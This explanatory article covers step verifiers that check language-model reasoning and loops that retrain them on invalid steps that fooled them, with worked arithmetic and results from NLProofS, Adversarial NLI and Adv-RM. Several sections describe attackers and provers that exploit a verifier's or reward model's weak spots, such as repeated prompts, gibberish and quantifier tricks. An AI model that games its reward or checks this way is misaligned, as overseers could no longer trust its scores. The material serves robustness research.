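# Retraining step verifiers on the invalid steps that fooled them

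## Step verifiers and the loop that retrains them

Language models answer hard questions by first writing out their reasoning, one inference after another. Any of those inferences can be wrong, and few readers will check every line of a long argument, so researchers have trained other models to check them. A step verifier takes the premises and conclusion of a single inference and accepts or rejects the inference. Developers use step verifiers to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to guide a search through partial solutions, and to supply the reward when they train the reasoning model.

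When a step verifier accepts a bad inference, its developers can label the inference as bad, add it to the training set, retrain the verifier and look for the next mistake. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes five rounds of a similar procedure on solutions to mathematics problems. It is unclear whether such rounds produce a verifier that people can trust on new arguments, or only one that no longer accepts the errors already found. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where developers can often check solutions against an answer key, but arguments in medicine, law or policy rarely have one.

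### Steps, provers and two kinds of error

A step is one inference in a written argument, consisting of one or more premises and the conclusion the writer draws from them. The model that writes the steps is called the prover, even when its output doesn't look like a mathematical proof. A step is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not the premises are true. "All mammals lay eggs, whales are mammals, so whales lay eggs" is a valid step from a false premise, and a step verifier should accept it, because checking whether premises are true is a separate task.

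Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *Verify to Amplify*. A verifier is a function h that takes a problem x and a sequence of steps τ₁, …, τₗ and returns YES if the last step is a valid inference from x and the earlier steps, assuming the earlier steps are correct. If an earlier step is faulty, h may return anything. The verifier accepts a whole argument only if it returns YES at every step.

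In logic, premises entail a conclusion when no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Research on ordinary language mostly uses a looser notion called textual entailment, in which premises entail a conclusion if a person who read them would typically infer it. An entailment classifier is a model trained to judge whether one text entails another in this looser sense, a task also called natural language inference (NLI).

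Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, adopted the loose standard for EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 worked explanations of grade-school science answers. Three trained annotators broke the explanations into 5,881 steps, in about 600 hours of paid work. Many of the steps are logically valid. For example, reflective objects reflect light and a mirror is a reflective object, so a mirror reflects light. An example of an invalid step starts from the premises that animal shells are usually hard and that hard things can serve as protection, and concludes that shells are usually hard *for* protection. Most readers accept this step, although neither premise is about what the hardness is for.

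A verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts an invalid step and a completeness error when it rejects a valid one. Balcan and colleagues argue that soundness errors are more serious because the system builds further reasoning on the mistake, whereas after a completeness error it can ask the prover to try again.

Both terms also belong to the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science, where soundness carries a condition that matters a good deal here. As *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines it, a soundness error means accepting a false claim even when the prover chooses its strategy adversarially. A verifier can have a low error rate on the steps that a prover happens to write and a high one on steps that somebody has picked because they pass. (Logicians use the same pair of words for properties of proof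 systems, and *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns readers not to mix the two usages up.)

### A verifier for science explanations

NLProofS is a proof generator with a step verifier, and it works on science in plain English rather than mathematics. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) introduced it in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* to explain how a hypothesis follows from a handful of given sentences, some of them irrelevant. Its output is a tree of steps leading from the sentences to the hypothesis. Its prover is T5-large, a text-to-text model with 737 million parameters. Earlier work had found that a prover given the hypothesis as input tends to generate unsupported intermediate conclusions that lead to it. Yang and colleagues still gave their prover the hypothesis, but added a separate verifier to catch those conclusions.

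That verifier is RoBERTa-large, a text classifier. It reads the premises of one step in random order, followed by the conclusion, and returns a validity score between 0 and 1. A simple rule turns step scores into a score for the proof. Every supporting sentence starts at 1. If a step s draws conclusion u from premises v₁, …, vₗ, then

score(u) = min( score(s), score(v₁), …, score(vₗ) )

and the score of the proof is the score of the hypothesis at its root. Suppose a step scores 0.9 and one of its premises is an intermediate conclusion that scored 0.6. The new conclusion gets 0.6. An argument is as good as its weakest step, so one low score sinks it, but by the same rule an invalid step that scores high does the argument no harm at all. In the running system score(s) is the average of the verifier's score and the prover's own likelihood for the step. A step that the verifier puts at 0.2 can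 thus reach 0.55 if the prover is confident enough. The search keeps generating steps and replacing weaker routes with stronger ones until nothing improves.

On the version of EntailmentBank with irrelevant sentences mixed in, NLProofS matched the reference proof exactly in 33.3% of cases, against 27.7% for the best earlier system. Exact matching counts good proofs as wrong if they differ from the reference, so a manual check of 100 steps from each of three systems is more informative. Yang and colleagues judged 43% of the steps valid for an earlier model that writes the whole proof in one go, 65% for their prover without the search, and 77% for the full system. Nearly a quarter of the full system's steps were still invalid, even though a verifier had guided the search. These errors can't all be blamed on the verifier, because its score made up only half of the average used to rate each step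 and the prover may not have proposed anything better.

The verifier's ability to catch errors depends on the invalid steps in its training data. Yang and colleagues took valid steps from the reference proofs, which contain no invalid ones, so they made pseudo-negatives by automatically corrupting valid steps. They removed some premises, or replaced one with an irrelevant sentence that shared keywords with the step. For EntailmentBank, they also made steps whose conclusion copies a premise. For RuleTaker, a second dataset of simple English generated from templates, they negated the conclusion.

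The copied premise is an odd member of this list because a sentence follows from itself. Yang and colleagues concede that such a step is "technically valid" but label it negative because it is useless, so the resulting score measures a blend of validity and usefulness. The bigger limitation is that pseudo-negatives cover only the errors that somebody thought to program. None of them reverses a conditional, takes a correlation for a cause, or treats a claim about some cases as a claim about all of them. On the science questions, a classifier could do well largely by checking how many of the conclusion's words appear in the premises, and no training example would penalize it for this.

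A larger model does not remove the difficulty. In *EviGen*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model of eight billion parameters to check explanations of clinical risk predictions. To get invalid steps, they had another model corrupt good ones in five ways, such as inventing a finding or changing a number. The verifier separated corrupted steps from sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.978 (the chance that a randomly chosen sound step outscores a randomly chosen corrupted one). They then used the verifier to rank ten uncorrupted explanations for each of 300 patients. A model acting as judge passed 42% of the lowest-ranked explanations and 54% of the rest. The top-ranked ones passed 57% of the time, slightly less often than those in second place. The measures differ and the judge was not a clinician, so these results don't show how much the verifier's performance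 dropped. Still, on uncorrupted explanations it could do little more than pick out the worst of ten.

This may be partly because synthetic edits can introduce superficial artefacts, which a model may learn in place of the error itself (*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, 2026). *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies logical reasoning, acknowledges that errors made from templates may not cover the range of errors that models make in open-ended writing.

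By 2025 and 2026, large language models had mostly replaced RoBERTa-sized classifiers as step verifiers. Many are process reward models (PRMs), whose step scores guide a prover's search or training, mostly in mathematics. Some still output only a score, while newer generative ones, as *StepWiser* (2025) describes them, write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *LogicTrack* (2026) takes another approach, translating each step into a formal language and passing it to a logic solver. The solver is reliable, but *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) points out that the translation isn't guaranteed to preserve the step's meaning.

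Soundness errors are still not rare outside mathematics. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), physicians labeled 305 segments of model-written reasoning about real urology cases. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 59% of the segments the physicians had marked as problematic, and a Gemini 3.1 model accepted 85%. "Problematic" included hedged and half-true statements, so not all of these segments are invalid steps in the strict sense, but a clinician would want them flagged.

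### The loop

If invented errors cover too little, the obvious remedy is to collect the errors that the verifier misses. A fooling step is an invalid step that the current verifier accepts. The labelling oracle is whatever supplies the true label of a step, whether people, an answer key, a logic program or another model. In the loop below, V(k) is the verifier in round k and D(k) is its training data.

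```
0. Start.    Train V(0) on D(0). Set k = 0.
1. Attack.   Collect steps meant to get past V(k).
             Keep those that V(k) accepts.
2. Label.    Have the labelling oracle mark each kept step
             valid or invalid. The invalid ones are the
             fooling steps of round k.
3. Mix.      D(k+1) = D(k) + fooling steps + fresh valid steps.
4. Retrain.  Train V(k+1) on D(k+1).
5. Repeat.   Set k = k + 1 and go back to 1. Stop when attacks
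             rarely succeed or the budget runs out.
```

The attacker in line 1 can be a person, a model that specialises in spoiling valid steps, or a prover that earns reward whenever the verifier accepts. The fooling rate of a round is the share of attempted attacks that the current verifier wrongly accepts.

Line 3 matters because a verifier trained on fooling steps alone could bring the fooling rate to zero by rejecting every step. Each batch therefore needs valid steps as well as invalid ones, preferably on the same topics and in the same style. The old data stay in because a verifier trained only on this round's errors may start accepting the previous round's again.

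The loop also changes the verifier's training data. A classifier such as the one in NLProofS is trained once on a fixed dataset, but in the loop, the steps in round 3 depend on which steps the round 2 verifier accepted. For this reason, Balcan and colleagues drop the usual assumption of a fixed data distribution and treat the verifier as a learner that receives an arbitrary sequence of arguments. The loop also makes the fooling rate hard to interpret, because the rate may fall between rounds if the verifier has improved or if the attacker is producing fewer new kinds of steps.

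### Some, most, all

Take an argument about a drug trial.

Every drug in the trial lowers blood pressure.
Some drugs that lower blood pressure cause fainting.
So some drug in the trial causes fainting.

The step is invalid because the trial might test only drugs A and B, while only drug C causes fainting. Logicians call this pattern the undistributed middle. Both premises mention drugs that lower blood pressure, but neither covers every drug in that class, so the drugs in the trial and the drugs that cause fainting may not overlap.

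Suppose the verifier accepts the step. The pseudo-negatives in NLProofS would not have prepared a classifier to reject it, because every word of the conclusion appears in the premises, no premise is missing or off topic, and the conclusion copies neither of them. The labelling oracle marks the step as invalid, it goes into the training data with others like it, and the retrained verifier rejects it. In the next round, the prover generates a step with the premise "*most* drugs that lower blood pressure cause fainting" and the rest unchanged. The verifier accepts this step, but it is also invalid, because if ten drugs lower blood pressure and eight of them cause fainting, the trial may be testing the other two.

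After the first round, the verifier may have learned the rule that the shared class must satisfy, or it may only have learned to reject any step with "some" in its premises. Either way, it would give the right verdict on the step that went into the training data. Its verdicts on neighbouring steps, all of which end in "so some drug in the trial causes fainting", would depend on which it had learned.

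| Premises | Valid? | Learned the word | Learned the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial drug lowers blood pressure; *some* drugs that do so cause fainting | No | rejects | rejects |
| Every trial drug lowers blood pressure; *most* drugs that do so cause fainting | No | accepts | rejects |
| Every trial drug lowers blood pressure; *all* drugs that do so cause fainting | Yes | accepts | accepts |
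| *Some* trial drugs lower blood pressure; *all* drugs that do so cause fainting | Yes | rejects | accepts |

The last row matters as much as the second. A verifier that has learned to treat a word as a sign of an invalid step will also reject valid steps that contain it. A team that tracks only the fooling rate will miss these completeness errors. Further rounds might help. As the prover moves from "most" to "many", "nearly all" and "nine in ten", the rule may become easier to fit than a growing list of exceptions. Or the prover may stop using quantifiers and present a correlation as a cause instead, and retraining would then have to start again on that fallacy.

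The word "most" is a second complication. If the trial had drawn five drugs at random from a large pool in which 60% cause fainting, the chance that none of the five does would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A sensible reader might well infer that some drug in the trial causes fainting, and textual entailment is judged by what readers infer. The step is a fooling step under the strict standard but arguable under the loose one, so the labelling oracle has to apply one standard consistently.

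### Why a 2% error rate is not small

It is tempting to stop the loop once soundness errors are rare. But verifiers mostly work as filters on many candidates, and filtering changes the arithmetic. Suppose 30% of a prover's candidate steps are invalid and the verifier accepts 2% of the invalid ones. A random candidate is then a fooling step with probability 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. Among 100 independent candidates, the probability of at least one fooling step is

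1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45.

A hundred is a realistic number, since the system in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) already sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one its verifier scored highest.

Whether that 45% does damage depends on how the system chooses. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among accepted candidates. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, τ the share of correct ones that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. With a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p), the chance of submitting a correct candidate after N samples is

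(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, this approaches a limit of a/s. Iyengar wrote the formula for whole answers, but it applies unchanged to steps. With p = 0.7, f = 0.02 and a verifier that accepts every valid step, the limit is 99.2%, so the rare invalid step that fools the verifier hardly matters. The filter is weaker on harder problems, where people need it most. If only 1% of candidates are valid, the same verifier's limit drops to 34%, and about two in three accepted steps are wrong. If the desired conclusion does not follow at all, no valid candidate exists, and the verifier will accept at least one of 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

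Picking the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one can improve or worsen results. Iyengar shows that the outcome depends on how often candidates at the very top of the score range are correct, and a verifier's average error rate is a poor guide to that.

The 45% figure assumes that fooling steps occur independently, which is doubtful. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language models serving as judges, so errors cluster on particular answers. They can also cluster on particular problems. If all the fooling steps fell on one problem in ten, they would make up 6% of candidates there instead of 0.6%. The chance of finding at least one in 100 samples would be 99.8% on those problems and zero on the others, for an average of about 10% rather than 45%. This clustering would also make the verifier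 easier to attack, because the weak spot would always be in the same place and a prover that trains against the verifier's score could learn to exploit it every time.

In mathematics, too, a solution is more likely to be wrong if the model needed more attempts to get it past the verifier. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts found that 28% of the solutions accepted after two attempts were wrong, compared with 35% after three to four attempts and 49% after five to eight.

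An ordinary prover, though, is slow to produce the invalid steps that fool the verifier, which the loop needs for retraining. With the figures above, a verifier that accepts every valid step accepts 706 of every 1,000 candidates, and 6 of those 706 are invalid. The labelling oracle would have to examine about 118 accepted steps to find one error worth training on. This is a good reason to use an attacker that writes invalid steps on purpose.

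## Deciding that an accepted step is invalid

The verifier has already accepted every fooling step, so its score can't reveal the error, and the label has to come from a separate oracle. If the oracle marks an invalid step as valid, retraining makes the verifier more likely to accept similar steps. If it marks a valid step as invalid, retraining produces a completeness error, in which the verifier rejects valid steps. Training on many examples can average out scattered labelling mistakes, but nothing in the loop can correct a mistake the oracle makes consistently.

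Most of the labelling rules now in use come from work on mathematics.

### Labels that depend on a known answer

The oracle that takes the least work is an answer key. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a program built on the algebra software SymPy compares each solution's final answer with the known answer to a grade-school problem. It labels only the solution as a whole, not the individual steps. The researchers acknowledge that this is "the easier case" and leave problems without known answers to future work.

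Checking the final answer against an answer key can't reveal invalid steps in a solution that ends correctly. Such steps seem to be common even in mathematics. For *Step-KTO* (2025), the language model QwQ reviewed another model's correctly answered solutions to MATH-500 problems and flagged at least one step as wrong in 27.3% of them. Some of these may be false alarms. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes a manual review of 90 correctly answered solutions in which a model had flagged a step. The false alarms included correct steps, assumptions and text that wasn't reasoning.

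Many of the real errors do little harm to the conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 pieces of model reasoning that contained an error but still reached the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and another seven had numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. Checking against an answer key would pass all 24, which may be acceptable to someone who only wants the answer but is a poor way to train a step verifier. When the final answer is wrong, the key doesn't show which step caused the error.

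Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, use final answers to label steps. They have a model try to introduce an error into one step of a correct solution to a mathematics problem. A second model, the solver, finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. If the solver reaches the correct answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered step, they label the altered step incorrect. They chose this rule because they consider language-model judges biased and human labelling too laborious.

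The strict thresholds suit errors that prevent the solver from reaching the right answer. If the solver notices an error and corrects it, the altered step no longer meets the 0% condition, so a more capable solver may leave more invalid steps unlabelled. The rule can also mislabel valid steps, since a true but unhelpful remark may lead the solver to try an approach that fails. If the solver still succeeds one time in five after such a remark, it has a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of failing eight attempts in a row, in which case the valid step would enter the training data as an error.

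Both rules are limited to questions with answer keys, which are rare outside mathematics. The non-mathematical questions that have them, such as medical exam questions, often offer only a few options. A solver that guesses after an invalid step will still be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so its success rate may not fall close to zero.

### Comparing a step with a reference

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a program instead of a solver. An error-writing model alters a step from a published solution, and the program compares the altered step with the original. The program first checks that the new step is a close variant. For example, its length must be between half and twice the original's, and the similarity of the two steps' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) must be between 0.5 and 0.9. It then checks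 whether the two steps are algebraically equivalent or give the same numbers, and whether the new one divides by zero or mixes up units. It also measures how many names, numbers and operators the steps share.

The weakness is that a valid step can differ from the reference. For example, x = 2 and y = 4 both follow from x + 3 = 5 and y = 2x, but a candidate step that concludes y = 4 is not equivalent to a reference step that concludes x = 2. The problem is worse in ordinary prose, where a valid step can be worded in many ways and there are often several valid next steps.

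The algebraic test gives no result when a step has no symbolic form, and most of the remaining measures compare wording. Take the valid version of the drug-trial step, in which *all* drugs that lower blood pressure cause fainting. Changing "all" to "some" makes the step invalid but barely affects its similarity to the original. The step stays valid if "cause fainting" becomes "make patients pass out", though this changes more of the text. A labeller that relied on edit distance would mark the paraphrase invalid and the step with "some" valid.

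Formal labels do work for English generated from a formal source. Each text in the RuleTaker dataset comes from a small logic program, so *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) could make every edit to both the sentences and the program. A solver then recomputed whether the conclusion still followed. The solver failed on fewer than 2% of edits.

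They also tried two standard attacks that swap words for synonyms, on the usual assumption that a small edit leaves the right label unchanged. The attacks appeared to fool the classifier 81% and 84% of the time, but with recomputed labels the rates fell to 22% and 10%. Most of the apparent successes were false, and training on them would have added many wrong labels to the data. In one example, a rule applies if Mark is smart. Describing him as "intelligent" instead breaks the inference, because the program treats the two words as unrelated.

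A human reader would say the inference still holds. The solver's labels are exact only under the program's rules, which treat anything they can't derive as false. One text states that anyone who is not happy is smart, and the correct label is that Sarah is smart, because nothing shows that she is happy. A legal brief or a medical report has no underlying program, so somebody would have to translate it into one first and risk changing its meaning.

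### When people disagree about what follows

People can label steps on any subject they understand. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write conclusions that would fool an entailment classifier, and paid others to label the conclusions without seeing the writer's label. They kept an example if the first three labellers agreed. Otherwise they asked two more and kept it if four of the five agreed. To limit disagreement, they asked only whether the conclusion followed, without separating contradictions from conclusions that the text leaves open.

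This rule is good at removing careless mistakes. Individual workers were right 93.2% of the time on a test set written mostly by the researchers. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that the rule would keep a wrong label would be below 1 in 2,500. But the rule is expensive and discards many examples. Of 11,000 conclusions written to fool a classifier that the team kept updating, 6,911 survived, compared with 7,684 of 11,000 written without a classifier. Some of the discarded conclusions were spam or ungrammatical. Others were cases on which people disagreed, so a verifier isn't trained on them, although an attacker can still use them.

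Mistakes are not independent when a step is debatable. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement about entailment is just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five published datasets and asked 50 people per pair to mark on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each. If the disagreement were noise, the judgements for a pair would cluster around a single value. For 20% of the pairs, they found a second cluster with substantial weight, and models with extra clusters generally predicted held-back judgements at least as well as a single-cluster model did. In one example, people split over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

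In a smaller experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their judgements rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory, since longer texts are also harder work for raters, but it is still discouraging for anyone labelling steps from long arguments. The published labels also matched the new majority on only 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

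The disagreement leans toward acceptance. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) found that annotators tend to accept a conclusion that doesn't strictly follow if it adds only a little to the premise or shares most of the premise's words. The step about animal shells in the previous section does both. An attacker that searches for steps the verifier accepts could easily find steps like this, and a majority of readers might then label them valid. In that case, adding more readers of the same kind would only make the wrong label look more certain.

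Whether an accepted step is invalid depends on the standard. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out that two annotators may bring different assumptions about context to the same pair and both be reasonable. Because of such disagreements, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to predict the whole spread of human judgements, and they object that strict instructions would make the task less natural. That objection matters less for a step verifier, because its developers usually want to know whether a conclusion follows. They can give labellers a written standard covering, for example, how to treat "most" and which background facts count as premises. The standard won't settle every case, but it at least ensures that labellers answer the same question.

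### Language models as labellers

Developers who can't afford to have several people judge each step may use several models instead. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, a collection of entailment questions with 100 human labels each (Nie et al., 2020, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*). The models disagreed with the human majority on 28% to 36% of the items. The test was hard because a third of the items came from the most disputed part of the collection, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. A more lasting problem is that the models made similar mistakes, so a majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model.

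Kohli measures the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18, and no number of similar judges could get past 1/φ, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes on three ChaosNLI tasks. The panel indicated how human opinion divides on an item about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels would. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes slightly improved accuracy.

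Disagreement between models can also serve as a label. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, apply this idea to models that score whole chat responses, so their evidence concerns neither mathematics in particular nor single steps. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. The attacker's reward is

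R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and λ is a weight of 8 to 12. This applies only while R₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary responses, and the attacker gets much less below that. Bukharin and colleagues label a response as bad if it clears that bar and the two models disagree about it far more than usual, by at least 1.96 standard deviations. No person needs to read it.

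Human judges checked samples of attacks on three leading reward models and agreed 100%, 83% and 79% of the time that the attack was worse than an ordinary response. These are decent labels, though the attacks were crude. One target gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, and another to long texts with gibberish in the middle. A language model would have been an unreliable replacement for the judges. Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the attacks on the target where people confirmed 83%.

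Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these examples per round and stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer worked. A chat model trained against the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained the conventional way. Adding more examples made results worse, and they attribute this to a lack of variety in the attacks.

Adv-RM needs no answer key or reference solution, so it is the easiest of the automatic rules to apply outside mathematics. But disagreement between its two models is informative only when it is extreme. In a test that used another reward model's scores as the true quality, disagreement had a correlation with quality of −0.70 on attacks and −0.05 on ordinary responses. An error that both models miss produces no disagreement, so the rule can't label it. Two step verifiers trained on the same artificially corrupted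 steps would probably miss many of the same errors, possibly including the undistributed middle.

### When valid steps outnumber the errors

Even an accurate labeller's flags become less reliable as the verifier improves. Suppose the verifier accepts 10,000 steps, of which 200 are invalid, and the labeller is wrong 2% of the time on both valid and invalid steps. The labeller flags 196 of the invalid steps and 196 of the 9,800 valid ones, so half of the new negative examples are valid steps. After some retraining, perhaps only 50 of the next 10,000 accepted steps are invalid. The labeller then flags 49 invalid steps and 199 valid ones, so about 80% of its flags are wrong.

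More generally, let q be the share of accepted steps that are invalid and e the labeller's error rate. The share of flags that are wrong is

e(1 − q) / ( e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q ),

which is exactly one half when q = e. Once invalid steps are rarer than the labeller's mistakes, most of the new negatives are false. An error rate of 2% is also optimistic. At the 6.8% that Wallace and colleagues measured for individual crowdworkers, 78% of the flags would be wrong in the first of these rounds.

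Training on those flags damages completeness, most of all on steps the labeller tends to misjudge, such as those with double negatives or unfamiliar technical terms. The flags also make it hard to know when to stop the loop. In the example, the number of invalid steps falls by 75%, but the number of flags falls by only 37%, from 392 to 248. A verifier that accepted no invalid steps would still get 200 flags per 10,000 steps, and a team that trusted them would keep retraining on valid steps labelled as errors.

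One remedy is to label a pool with more errors in it. If an attacker writes invalid steps on purpose and half of the accepted steps are invalid, the same labeller's flags are wrong only 2% of the time. Another remedy is to check every flagged step again and keep only those flagged twice. In the first round this takes 392 extra labels, compared with 10,000 to relabel every step. The second check helps less if the second labeller makes the same mistakes as the first.

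| Invalid steps per 10,000 accepted | Wrong flags, one check | Wrong flags, independent second check | Wrong flags, second check repeats 40% of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | under 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 50% | 2% | 29% |
| 50 | 80% | 8% | 62% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 40% comes from the correlation Kohli measured. If two labellers have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation φ, the second repeats a given mistake of the first with probability e + φ(1 − e). With e = 0.02 and φ = 0.39, this is about 0.40. Kohli's models had much higher error rates, so their correlation may not hold for labellers this accurate, but the last column is probably a better guide than the third to how well a second language model would do. A person who checks a model's flags, or a logician who checks a crowd's, is more likely to make different mistakes.

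Expert time is best spent on the steps that both labellers flagged. With independent checks in the first round, the two labellers would disagree about 196 of the 392 flagged steps, and only about four of the disputed steps would actually be invalid. Dropping all 196 would save the expert's time and lose few invalid steps. The steps that both labellers flagged include any valid ones that both mistook for invalid. An expert who reads a sample of them can estimate how many are wrong and amend the written standard if the same kind of valid step keeps turning up. The second check also doesn't catch the four invalid steps that the first labeller passed as valid. If the developers take their fresh valid steps from the same pool, those four go back into training as examples of good reasoning.

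## Entailment classifiers retrained on errors written by people

People can write invalid steps as well as label them. In adversarial data collection, crowdworkers write examples to fool a classifier, see its prediction immediately and earn a bonus for each example it gets wrong. The best-documented runs date from 2019 to 2021 and used ordinary English rather than mathematics.

The task was entailment, which is close to what a step verifier does, but the premise was a whole passage, often from an encyclopedia or an old book. Workers could also earn the bonus with a valid conclusion that the classifier rejected, so the fooling rates in this section mix soundness errors with completeness errors.

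### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected *Adversarial NLI* in three rounds. They gave each worker a short passage and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither), and the worker wrote a conclusion that fit the label. If the classifier chose the right label, the worker tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. Other workers checked the conclusions that had fooled the classifier. The training data also included conclusions that had not fooled it, but the test sets contained only verified ones that had.

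In round 1, workers tried to fool BERT-Large, a text classifier from 2018 trained on two older entailment collections, SNLI and MNLI. In round 2, they faced the stronger RoBERTa, trained on the same collections plus a fact-checking dataset and the round 1 data. Nie and colleagues trained several copies from different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. Round 3 used RoBERTa again, with the round 2 data added to its training, and drew passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

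Counting only verified cases, workers fooled the target with 18.3% of their conclusions in round 1, 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3. The drop after round 1 is weak evidence about the effect of retraining, because RoBERTa replaced BERT at the same time. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare because the architecture and the limit on attempts stayed the same. On Wikipedia passages, the rate fell modestly, from 8.1% to 6.9%, with 45,460 new training examples.

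Nie and colleagues also trained BERT on the growing dataset and tested it on each round's errors. Guessing would score about 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| plus round 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| plus round 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |

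Each batch of data raised BERT's score on the test from the same round by at least 12 points, but raised its score on the next round's test by only about four, to roughly the level of guessing. Retraining seems to have removed one exploit at a time, though the tests exaggerate this pattern. The tests for rounds 2 and 3 contain only conclusions that fooled a classifier already trained on the earlier rounds, so they would rarely include a kind of error that the earlier data had taught it to catch. Retraining did little harm to performance on MNLI, where BERT lost about a point and RoBERTa went from 90.8% to 91.0%.

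A RoBERTa classifier given only the conclusions, with the passages removed, scored 49.7% on the round 1 test, against 73.8% for the classifier given both. On rounds 2 and 3 the difference was under three points (46.3% against 48.9%, and 42.8% against 44.4%), so the passages added almost nothing to the full classifier's accuracy on the hardest examples. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tests rather than poor training data, since RoBERTa trained on the new data alone reached 86% on MNLI.

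As the classifiers improved, the workers' examples relied less often on numbers and dates. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had a linguist sort 3,200 of the examples by the reasoning they required, which took several hundred hours. Numbers and dates mattered in 40.8% of the round 1 examples, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. Retraining may have fixed the classifiers' trouble with numbers and led the workers to try other attacks, but these percentages don't establish this.

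The change in passages explains the fall better. Across all three rounds, 39.7% of the examples about Wikipedia passages involved numbers. Rounds 1 and 2 each contributed 1,000 of those examples and round 3 contributed 200, so the share in round 3 must also have been about 40%. The overall share fell because the fiction, news and how-to guides contained fewer numbers for workers to use. The evidence is better for a shift in what Williams and colleagues call basic inferences, such as negation, comparison, and cause and effect. Their share rose from 31.4% to 41.2% between rounds 1 and 2, when every passage still came from Wikipedia, though the target had changed from BERT to RoBERTa.

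### Errors that belong to one model

After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored slightly lower than the older BERT on the round 3 test, although it was the better classifier on MNLI. Workers had written that test to fool RoBERTa. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained a range of models on SNLI and MNLI alone and tested them on the three rounds. On rounds 2 and 3 most of them did no better than guessing, so the workers had found errors that many models share. But RoBERTa-large scored well below chance, which suggests that some of the errors were specific to it. Phang and colleagues consider this evidence limited because workers had targeted only two of the tested models.

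Testing a retrained verifier on the steps that fooled its predecessor makes almost any change look like an improvement, because the predecessor scores zero on those steps by construction, as BERT did in round 1. Even a different random seed can raise the score. The RoBERTa copies that took turns as the target scored 19% and 20% on tests made of conclusions that had each fooled one of them.

Phang and colleagues also filtered two ordinary entailment test sets, SNLI and MNLI, keeping only the examples that were hard for a given model. The stronger the model, the less the human annotators had agreed about the remaining examples. If the same holds for a step verifier, the steps that still fool it after several rounds will increasingly have debatable labels.

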